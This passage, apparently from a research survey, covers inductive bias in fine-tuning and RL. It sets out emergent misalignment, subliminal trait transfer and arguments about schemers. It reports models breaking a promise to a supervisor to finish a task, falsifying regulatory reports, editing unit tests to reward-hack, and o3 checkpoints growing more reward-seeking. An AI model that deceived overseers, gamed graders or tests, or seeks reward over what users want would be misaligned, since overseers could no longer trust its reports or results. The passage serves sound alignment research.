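A network may have learned neither of the rules the experimenter chose to compare. Cue-conflict images make this visible because many answers match neither cue. It is easy to miss when there are only two possible outputs, since every answer agrees with one rule or the other. A network that answers −1 on the unseen pair in the first example may follow the sum rule, or it may answer −1 whenever x₁ is −1 or whenever the input is unfamiliar. Testing several kinds of inputs on which the rules disagree can exclude some of these alternatives, but never all of them.

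It is also hard to say what counts as one feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that there is no general, rigorous definition, which is why such studies use partly artificial data like the digits paired with vehicles. The features in those datasets are easy to separate, but natural features overlap, as the dispute over texture and local shape shows. A preference that is strong in artificial data may be weaker or absent when features overlap.

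Changing the encoding can reverse which rule a network prefers. Suppose the network in the two-input example receives x₁ and z = x₁x₂ instead of x₁ and x₂. The new inputs carry the same information, since x₂ = x₁z, but the product rule is now z, which has degree 1, and the sum rule is x₁ + x₁z − 1, which has degree 2. With the same scaling of features by degree and d = 15, the model's output on the unseen pair changes from −2.52 to 0.77. The preference for low degree is unchanged, but it now favours the product rule.

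A network's hidden layers also encode the input for the layers after them. If earlier training has produced a unit that computes x₁x₂, the product rule may be the easier one to learn, whatever the format of the original input. Probes of pretrained models therefore measure the effects of the earlier data along with any bias of the architecture and optimiser.

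## How pretrained language models extend narrow fine-tuning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing to train it on a much smaller dataset showing the behaviour they want. A few thousand examples leave almost everything about the model's behaviour undetermined, so the inductive bias matters even more than usual. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights rather than random ones, which changes where the bias comes from.

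In the linear models described earlier, the result of training depends on the starting point and on the features that define the tangent kernel. In a pretrained model, both come from the pretraining data. If the model stays nearly linear in its weights during fine-tuning, as some recent evidence suggests, the inductive bias of fine-tuning comes largely from pretraining.

### The inductive bias probe

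In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a test of whether a pretrained model has an inductive bias towards a particular world model, meaning a set of underlying states and a rule that gives the state for each input. In the board game Othello, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the position on the board. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a learner that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike.

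For outputs that are either 0 or 1, the probe works as follows:

1. Assign 0 or 1 to every state at random.
2. Draw 100 inputs, label each according to its state, and fine-tune the pretrained model on them.
3. Record the fine-tuned model's predictions on a fixed set of other inputs.
4. Repeat with 100 such datasets, starting from the same pretrained model each time.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the fine-tuned models.

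The probe uses two scores instead of accuracy, because the fine-tuning data do not determine the right answer for a new state. R-IB is higher when inputs with the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is higher when inputs with different states get different predictions. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB.

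Vafa and colleagues pretrained five architectures on Othello games and on a much simpler lattice problem, in which a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. All five architectures learned to predict legal moves more than 99% of the time. Their probe scores were much less impressive. (Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer architectures that, like recurrent networks, carry a summary of the sequence forward.)

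| Pretrained model | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

Starting from random weights, the transformer on Othello had an R-IB of 0.708 and a D-IB of 0.843. Pretraining left R-IB almost unchanged and lowered D-IB. The pretrained transformer separated different boards less well when they allowed the same next moves (0.458) than when they did not (0.625). Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group boards by their legal next moves, which is all that pretraining required them to learn.

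These scores are hard to interpret on their own. D-IB counts two boards as equally different whether they differ in one square or in every square. A learner that represented every square and generalised smoothly would often give similar boards the same label, which would lower its D-IB. Boards with the same legal moves are probably more similar than average, so smooth generalisation could also explain part of the grouping by legal moves. The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. Going from 10 to 500 examples lowered the transformer's R-IB from 0.862 to 0.578 and raised its D-IB from 0.363 to 0.853.

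Pretraining helped on tasks that depend on the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to report which colour had more pieces, its accuracy was 95.6% with pretraining and 75.4% without, even though pretraining had not improved its probe scores. Across architectures, however, better probe scores went with better performance on this task and two similar ones.

### Planets without Newton's law

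In the best-known application of the probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. The model predicted new orbits almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it on simple functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After fine-tuning, the model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

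Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of gravity, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r². They applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of them did not contain the distance r. When applied to the predictions of a simple predictor with access to the true state, symbolic regression found the right law every time. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the predictions for all five samples came from one fine-tuned model, so the formulas may differ only because no short formula fits its predictions well.

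### A missing bias or a missing world model

Fine-tuning did not lead this model to Newton's law, but the pretrained model may still have contained the relevant information. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) repeated the orbital test and compared fine-tuning with a linear readout, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and leaves the network unchanged. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar settings, the readout's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.45 for a readout from the raw positions and 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and fine-tuning on these data weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance.

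*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) finds that a linear readout of an Othello model identifies the contents of each square with 99% accuracy if it labels the pieces "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, well above what is possible without tracking captures. A readout alone doesn't show that the model uses this information, but *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that does. Li and colleagues edited a model's internal board, and its predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Models can therefore use the board for the task they were trained on without relying on it when they learn a new one. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that behavioural tests cannot establish that a world model is missing unless they fully elicit the model's abilities, and fine-tuning on 100 examples may well not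 elicit them fully.

The result also depends on how the experimenter presents the data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so at the start of training the model's representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions the transformer could see. Newton's law requires only the two most recent positions. A linear readout recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) when the context was two positions. With 100 positions, it recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998).

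The transformer with the long context had learned something closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's, and it predicted future positions more accurately. The probe tests only for a world model that the experimenter chose in advance, so it can miss a different one that suits the task better. It can still measure inductive bias, because the aim is to learn how a model extends a small dataset, and any useful information that fine-tuning destroys affects how the model does this.

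### Emergent misalignment

Chat models have no agreed list of underlying states, but researchers can still fine-tune them on data that fit two rules. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The data fit a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (do harm). The resulting model often gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that experts surveyed before the result was published had not expected it, and describes the same effect in a model with only half a billion weights.

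*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear in the original study when the code was secure or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in eight other domains, but not after fine-tuning on correct advice. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training cannot fully explain the effect.

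Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also caused broad misalignment. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. They found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they call a toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

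Some of the findings are sensitive to details of the data and scoring. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found a rapid recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment scores for identical outputs change substantially with the choice of judge and threshold.

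### Why the general solution wins

To find out why training arrives at the broad rule, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model to follow the narrow one in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice from other domains did not limit the bad behavior to medical questions. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When they diluted the bad advice enough to remove general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

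Training on the bad medical advice with a penalty for changes outside medicine worked better. The penalty was the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on questions from other domains. Models trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists, although ordinary fine-tuning does not find it.

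They compared the narrow and general solutions for three kinds of fine-tuning. One learned a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to the activations. The other two used LoRA adapters, which change a weight matrix by adding a low-rank matrix to it, with ranks of 1 and 32. The comparison had three parts:

- They scaled each solution up and down and measured its training loss. The general solution reached a lower loss, and its best norm was typically smaller.
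- They replaced part of each solution with random noise perpendicular to it, as in a flatness test. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster.
- They removed the KL penalty and continued training from the narrow solution. The steering vector and the LoRA adapters both reverted to general misalignment.

A small calculation shows how the features learned in pretraining could produce this pattern. Suppose fine-tuning can adjust two weights. The first acts through a feature of size 1 that makes harmful answers more likely on every question. The second acts through a feature of size 0.3 that is active only on medical questions. To raise the log-odds of a harmful medical answer by 5, the weights must satisfy

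w₁ + 0.3w₂ = 5.

The purely narrow solution is (0, 16.7). Gradient descent from zero on a squared loss reaches (4.59, 1.38), whose norm is only 4.79. This solution also raises the log-odds on every non-medical question by 4.59. With cross-entropy, even the narrow solution leaves some gradient. If training continues without a penalty, each step increases w₁ more than three times as much as w₂, so the model becomes generally harmful. The bias is the ordinary preference for small weight changes, and the feature sizes determine which solution it favours.

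In the real comparison, the general solution also fits the training data better, so the loss itself accounts for part of the preference, and only the rest is a choice between equally good fits. In a comment under the post, one of its authors suggests that the narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and that its loss is high when it misclassifies one. For example, suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.9, while the narrow model gives a probability of 0.99 on 95% of the questions and 0.01 on the 5% that it misclassifies. The narrow model's average probability is higher (0.941), but its average loss is 0.240, more than twice the general model's 0.105.

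A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful ones as medical. Another pointed out that the KL penalty is an extra constraint, which could by itself keep the training loss higher. However, the model reverted to the general solution after the penalty was removed. This is some evidence against the second explanation, since continued training could have improved the narrow solution and did not. It remains unclear why pretraining produces such an efficient representation of general misalignment.

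### Searching for a better minimum

If other solutions fit the data equally well with less broad misalignment, a different training path might find them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules with one model and one dataset of risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had equal or lower training loss than the other and clearly better alignment on unrelated questions. They found none, and the largest differences shrank as they tested on more questions, as expected from noise.

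The search varied only the learning rate, and every run used LoRA and started from the same weights. It is therefore weak evidence about the full range of possible solutions, and the KL experiment shows that a narrow solution exists at a somewhat higher loss. The search is better evidence that ordinary learning-rate tuning will not avoid the problem. In networks trained from random weights, by contrast, large learning rates can lead to quite different features.

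The original model gives some indication of where the misalignment will appear. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the original model's activations on each test question before fine-tuning and used them to predict the alignment score afterwards. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. Scores from the pretrained model without chat training also correlated with the final scores, but only at about 0.30.

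Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a simpler predictor, the distance between a test prompt and the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Closer prompts drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. The −0.73 figure overstates how predictable a single prompt is, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer. The tangent kernel would suggest an effect in this direction, since a training step should have more influence on inputs that the model already represents as similar.

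The format of the data affects this similarity. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half. The direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice was similar to the one in a model trained on bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated to the one in a model trained on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

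Li and colleagues argue from these results that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona. When they prompted models to be evil, the harmfulness of the answers had no consistent relation to distance. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character that affects every prompt equally. But it conflicts less with the toxic persona feature than they suggest, because a shared feature could still respond more strongly to prompts that resemble the training data.

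### Subliminal learning

In emergent misalignment, the training examples are bad in some way that a person can recognise. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) explains that a teacher model receives a prompt that makes it prefer owls, for example, and then generates sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers also comes to prefer owls.

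Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different random weights, and their theory explains why a shared start helps. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is small. On any input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about ∇f(x)·δ. One gradient step on the squared difference moves the student by η(∇f(x)·δ)∇f(x). The inner product of this step with δ is

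η(∇f(x)·δ)²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the two models start from unrelated weights, the teacher's outputs no longer have this relation to the student's gradients. The argument does not say how far the student moves or which traits it acquires.

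*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested transfer between two families of pretrained models, OLMo and Qwen, and found none. For example, a Qwen student named the tiger as its favourite in 8.4% of answers before training on an OLMo teacher's numbers and 2.6% after. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between base models (models without chat training) that did not share initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. Sometimes one model could teach the other but not the reverse.

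*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile these results. Teacher and student need similar internal structures linking a preference to slight changes in the numbers. A shared starting point guarantees such structures, but separate pretraining might also produce them. Shuffling the numbers is enough to remove the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that much of the signal lies in a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

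Subliminal learning gives unusually clear evidence about initialisation because different student models can be fine-tuned on the same data. If one student learns to prefer owls and another learns only to produce similar numbers, the cause must be a difference between the students before fine-tuning.

### Whether these tendencies are inductive biases

Researchers disagree about whether to call tendencies like these "inductive biases". The term usually refers to much lower-level preferences, such as those for low frequencies or small norms, which can be defined without knowing what the network is for. Tendencies to become generally harmful or to seek reward are described using human concepts. Some researchers therefore prefer the term "generalisation propensities", though they still draw ideas from the older literature on inductive bias.

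Mitchell's definition covers a preference between a narrow and a broad rule, so the case for a separate term is practical. To predict emergent misalignment from a theorem that training favours small norms, one must also know which rule needs the smaller change in a particular pretrained model. One cannot tell this from the wording of the rules. "Give bad medical advice" is hardly longer than "give harmful answers", but it would need a larger change to the weights.

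The norm measurements by Soligo and colleagues suggest that a low-level preference can produce a high-level tendency once the model's features are fixed. Calling this tendency an inductive bias is misleading mainly if it implies a fixed property of transformers rather than a property of one particular pretrained model.

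## Which motives reinforcement learning favours among equally rewarded ones

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model with scores instead of examples to copy. The model produces a response, a grader scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be another model or an automatic check, such as unit tests that run the model's code. RL that uses automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

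Training increases the expected reward, Σ π(a)r(a), where π(a) is the probability of response a and r(a) is its reward. This sum does not include the model's motive, meaning an aim that predicts what the model will do when different aims call for different responses. One model may write working code because the user asked for it, and another because it expects a test to check the code, but they earn the same reward if the code is the same. When motives call for the same responses throughout training, inductive bias therefore determines which one the model learns.

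### The agent that ran past the coin

Lauro Langosco and colleagues gave the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on the coin game mentioned earlier, with the coin always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so it had kept its skills but used them to pursue a different goal. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin.

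In this game, moving right was useful at almost every step, whereas the coin mattered only at the end, so the experiment does not show that RL prefers places to objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a more general pattern by training agents on one or more tasks in sequence. They compared over 100 such training pipelines in more than 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drive generalisation. This resembles the preference for large features in linear models.

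For a language model, the coin corresponds to what the developer wants, and the end of the level might correspond to a high score from the grader. Some researchers worry more about a third possibility, that a model has an unrelated long-term goal and behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue that goal later.

### The counting and simplicity arguments

Joe Carlsmith calls such models schemers in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether ordinary training would produce them. A schemer in this sense understands that it is in training, has a goal that extends beyond the current task, and seeks reward now as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument that training would favour schemers counts the goals that fit:

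1. To earn high reward, a model that does not scheme needs a fairly specific goal, such as doing the task or getting a high score.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to behave well for now.
3. So there are many more kinds of schemer that earn high reward than kinds of non-schemer.
4. Other things being equal, training should therefore produce a schemer.

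The step from 3 to 4 assumes that each kind of model is about equally likely. Carlsmith does not rely on this assumption, and argues more loosely that if there are many ways to be a schemer with high reward, and nobody has a good account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at roughly 25% for goal-directed models that are trained with standard methods and sophisticated enough to scheme.

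Unlike the counting argument, the simplicity argument assumes that training favours simpler models. It also assumes that a non-schemer's goal must match what the grader rewards, which may be complicated. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including the simplest, so the simplest model with high reward is probably a schemer.

How much this matters depends on the number of bits involved. If each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, a goal that is ten bits shorter makes a model about a thousand times as likely. But a schemer also has to work out that its goal calls for good behaviour in training. If the machinery for this takes 20 extra bits, the schemer is about a thousand times less likely overall. Carlsmith doubts that the savings are large, since an advanced model already represents many possible goals and may need few bits to point to any one of them. A schemer's additional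 reasoning also takes computation, which training may penalise.

### The comparison with overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict overfitting. A function that only has to fit the training data can do anything on other inputs, so there are far more such functions than ones that also do well on new data. By the counting argument, training should therefore find one that overfits. The 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 have 10^10,000 possible labellings, nearly all with an accuracy close to 10%, but trained networks reach 95%.

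They parody the simplicity argument in a similar way. A network that memorises its training data can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer, so a preference for simplicity should favour memorisation. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

The second parody is weaker than the first because it ignores how long a program must be to memorise the training labels. A list of those labels is longer than the description of a network that compresses well enough for a useful generalisation bound. Under a preference for short programs, the simplicity of giving a constant answer on new inputs does not make up for the length of the list.

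Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made a related reply to the first parody. He argued that the count should run over programs or settings of the weights, which gives simple functions more of the total than counting all functions equally. Experiments with random weights support such a measure in small networks, and the measure does not predict overfitting. It also combines the two arguments for scheming. If a million different schemers each need 20 more bits to specify than one honest model, together they are about as likely as that model, since 2²⁰ is about a million. But nobody has measured the number of schemers or the extra bits they need in a real network, so this version of the argument is coherent but does not show which outcome is more likely.

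Good performance on test data is also not evidence against scheming in particular. An overfitted network fails on held-out examples, but a schemer passes them by definition, as long as the examples look like training or evaluation. Belrose and Pope show that an outcome is not likely just because there are many ways it could happen. This removes one reason to expect schemers but does not by itself justify a probability as low as 0.1%.

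The arguments for and against expecting scheming therefore rest on different assumptions about inductive bias. The strict counting argument requires training to have almost no preference between goals, at least as the argument lists them. The simplicity argument requires a preference for simplicity strong enough that saving a few bits in the goal outweighs the extra reasoning scheming takes and whatever the model already learned in pretraining. Expecting almost no scheming requires assuming that the bias that makes networks classify new images correctly also leads them to the intended motive. The coin agent is a reason to doubt that assumption, although running to the end of a level is very different from scheming.

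Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a goal is a separate part of a model that training could swap without changing the rest. If a model's aims consist of many learned habits, there may be no distinct goals to count. The number of conceivable goals then matters less than which patterns of reasoning the pretrained model already produces and what happens to them when RL begins.

### How a rare motive spreads

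Suppose one response in 10,000 comes from reasoning about what the grader wants. The log-odds of this trait are ln(1/9,999), or −9.21. If each training step raises the log-odds by 0.1, the trait's share of responses changes as follows.

| Training steps | Share of responses with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 46 | 1% |
| 92 | 50% |
| 138 | 99% |

For the first third of this run, tests on a few hundred responses would probably miss the trait. But the assumed steady rise of 0.1 is generous, because the simplest policy-gradient update can reinforce only what the model produces. The log-odds therefore rise at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's current share. If the rate is 0.1·p(1 − p), the trait needs about 100,000 steps to reach one half, instead of 92. At the start, a batch of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of not containing the trait at all.

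*Physics of RL* develops a toy model of this process for reward-seeking, which means choosing behaviour according to what one believes the grader rewards. Let S be the average reward of reward-seeking responses and L the average reward of the others. The expected reward is then

pS + (1 − p)L.

Training makes reward-seeking more common as long as S is greater than L, the local skill, which is assumed to consist of habits suited to one environment. Both S and L change during training, because both kinds of response improve with practice. Reward-seeking can therefore spread because it starts with an advantage or because it improves faster. If the local habits catch up first, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stops spreading.

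This is why the variety of the training environments matters. Suppose again that the log-odds of reward-seeking rise by 0.1 per step, but only for the first 50 steps in each environment, after which the local habits are just as good. With 100 steps in a single environment, the log-odds rise by 5 and reward-seeking ends at 1.5%. If the same 100 steps are split evenly between two environments, the advantage lasts throughout training. The log-odds then rise by 10 and reward-seeking ends at 69%, provided the trait carries over fully from one environment to the other. If it does not carry over at all, it ends at 1.5% in each environment.

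The summary of *Physics of RL* describes a scaling law for this effect. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate, and the boundary between dominating and not is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity gave the same qualitative result. However, the simulations assumed that reward-seeking earns more on average than the local skills and transfers at least as well, so they don't test much of what is in question. A reader pointed out that reward-seeking may be of little use without the local skills, since knowing that a test will check the code does not help a model that cannot program.

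The toy model is also limited because it compares reward-seeking only with local habits. A general intention to do what the user asks could transfer just as well. Where the grader rewards exactly what the user wants, both motives lead to the same reward, so neither has an advantage. Reward-seeking has an advantage where the grader is flawed, for example when a program can pass the tests without doing the task.

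Training can change the balance between two motives even when it rewards them equally. Suppose motive A produces 10% of a model's responses and motive B 1%, and that both always earn a reward of 1, while all other responses earn 0. In the simplest policy-gradient model, with one adjustable score for each of the three groups, A's score rises faster than B's because the model samples A more often. By the time 99% of responses earn the reward, A produces 98.6% of all responses and B only 0.4%, so the ratio between them has grown from 10 to 1 to about 250 to 1. An update that multiplied the odds of both by the same factor would have kept the ratio at 10 to 1, so the outcome depends on the update rule as well as the starting point.

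*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the alignment research group Geodesic, calls these effects "rich-get-richer dynamics". Geodesic concentrates on the properties that a model has acquired from pretraining and early fine-tuning by the time heavy RL begins. If the toy models are right about this, counting all conceivable goals is a poor way to predict which goal training will produce. A goal that the starting model almost never acts on gets little reinforcement, however many variants of it one can list.

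### Trait Selection Decomposition

In real training, a trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. A first-order calculation shows how. Let a and b be two responses drawn independently from the model, let A(a) be the reward of a minus the average reward, and let T(b) be 1 if b has the trait and 0 otherwise. After a small policy-gradient step of size η, the trait's probability changes by approximately

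η · E[A(a) · K(a, b) · T(b)],

where K(a, b) is the inner product of the gradients of log π(a) and log π(b). It plays the same role as the tangent kernel, measuring how much a step that makes a more likely also makes b more likely. When a has the trait, the product describes direct reinforcement. When a lacks it, the trait changes as a side effect of training on something else, as when bad medical advice makes a model harmful on other subjects.

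In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for such pressures. TSD quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower the rate at which a model shows a trait. It is meant to let researchers compare and test claims about RL that have mostly been qualitative, and find which pressures make misaligned traits more common. Van der Weij and colleagues verified it empirically across several RL pipelines and models.

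The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. As the example with two environments shows, more variety leaves less practice for each local habit, while a general strategy gets practice in every environment. However, varying the position of the coin corrected the coin agent's aim. Variety helps in this way when it separates the intended aim from the unintended one and the reward favours the intended one. It does not help in this way against reward-seeking, because reward-seeking leads to high reward in every environment where the model can tell what the grader rewards.

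Applying such a framework requires deciding which responses have the trait. This is easy for a trait like using a particular word, but hard for a motive that leads to the same responses as other motives. Some models write about their graders in their reasoning, but a model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it.

### The contrastive test

To measure reward-seeking, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, change what a model believes about its grader and watch whether its behaviour changes. A simpler method is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a model from OpenAI's o3 line answered 4. Such prompts are unreliable because a capable model may recognise them as tests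 and choose the answer it thinks the testers want.

They therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that present a claim as true. The documents described what a grader rewards but never showed a model acting on that information. The first experiments used three Python style choices with no right answer, such as whether to build a list with a list comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop.

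Teaching the model one preference was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes list comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. So each set of documents also gave an opposing authority the opposite preference. If G is the grader, D is a developer or other authority, and f is a feature such as using list comprehensions, the experiment goes as follows:

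1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents in which G prefers f and D prefers the alternative.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the preferences are the other way round.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and record how often each uses f.

The grader gap is the difference between the two rates:

rate of f when G prefers f − rate of f when D prefers f.

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the developer, and zero for one that uses list comprehensions 70% of the time regardless of the documents.

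A gap of zero can also mean that the grader's and the developer's preferences matter equally. Suppose the grader's preference shifts the log-odds of f by g, and the developer's shifts them by d in the opposite direction. The gap in log-odds between the two copies is then 2(g − d), which can grow because g rises or because d falls. The test therefore measures the grader's influence relative to the developer's.

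### The trend in o3

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from an RL run that trained o3's capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, two directions, and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. They averaged the results over 14 kinds of programming task.

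The grader's advantage over each of the three other authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints, while pairings without the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear for short Python problems and a task about keeping promises, but mixed for ordinary programming exercises and tasks with a moral dilemma.

The flat results for the other pairings are weaker evidence than they seem. If users and developers have equal influence, the gap between them stays at zero even if RL makes the model respond more strongly to everything it reads. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the trend. They chose EU law for one pairing because it should have little influence on programming style. If so, the growing gap cannot come only from the model giving less weight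 to developers.

They found a larger effect on honesty. In this test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to complete the task. One set of documents said the grader rewards completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap (points) |
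|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before the fine-tuning. Reading that the leadership wanted honesty therefore hardly changed its behaviour, while reading that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the deception. A drive to complete every task would not explain this, because completing the task required breaking the promise in both conditions. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

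Other signs of reward-seeking changed much less. In tests designed to elicit it, the early and late checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of their transcripts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%. Either these tests miss a change that the contrastive method detects, or the change is narrower than the honesty results suggest.

### Tests on models with known training

Nobody has independent knowledge of o3's motives, so Højmark and colleagues also tested their method on models whose training gave the researchers some idea of the right answer. They fine-tuned three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, one each to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified which authority each copy was trained to please. On the other three kinds of task, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards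 the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and training had moved the copy towards users, but not far enough to reverse the leaning.

A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained with RLVR to reward-hack. They had learned to get high scores by editing the unit tests instead of solving the problems. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the grader gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b took to hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

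A model can reward-hack without seeking reward. It could learn to edit test files as a habit, without representing a grader. But the documents never mentioned test files, so such a habit would not explain why the reward-hacking models changed their choice between loops and list comprehensions. The result is good evidence that this training had a broader effect, at least in gpt-oss-120b.

### No effect in Olmo 3

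An independent replication attempt, published on 4 December 2026, found no such effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, which promises in its *Olmo 3* announcement to give access to the training data and every stage of the models' development.

| Model | Comparison | Change in the grader's favour |
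|---|---|---|
| o3 line, without safety training | Early and late in a capabilities RL run | Clear increase on average |
| gpt-oss-120b | Before and after training that rewarded hacking | 33 to 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | Before and after training that rewarded hacking | 2 to 15 points |
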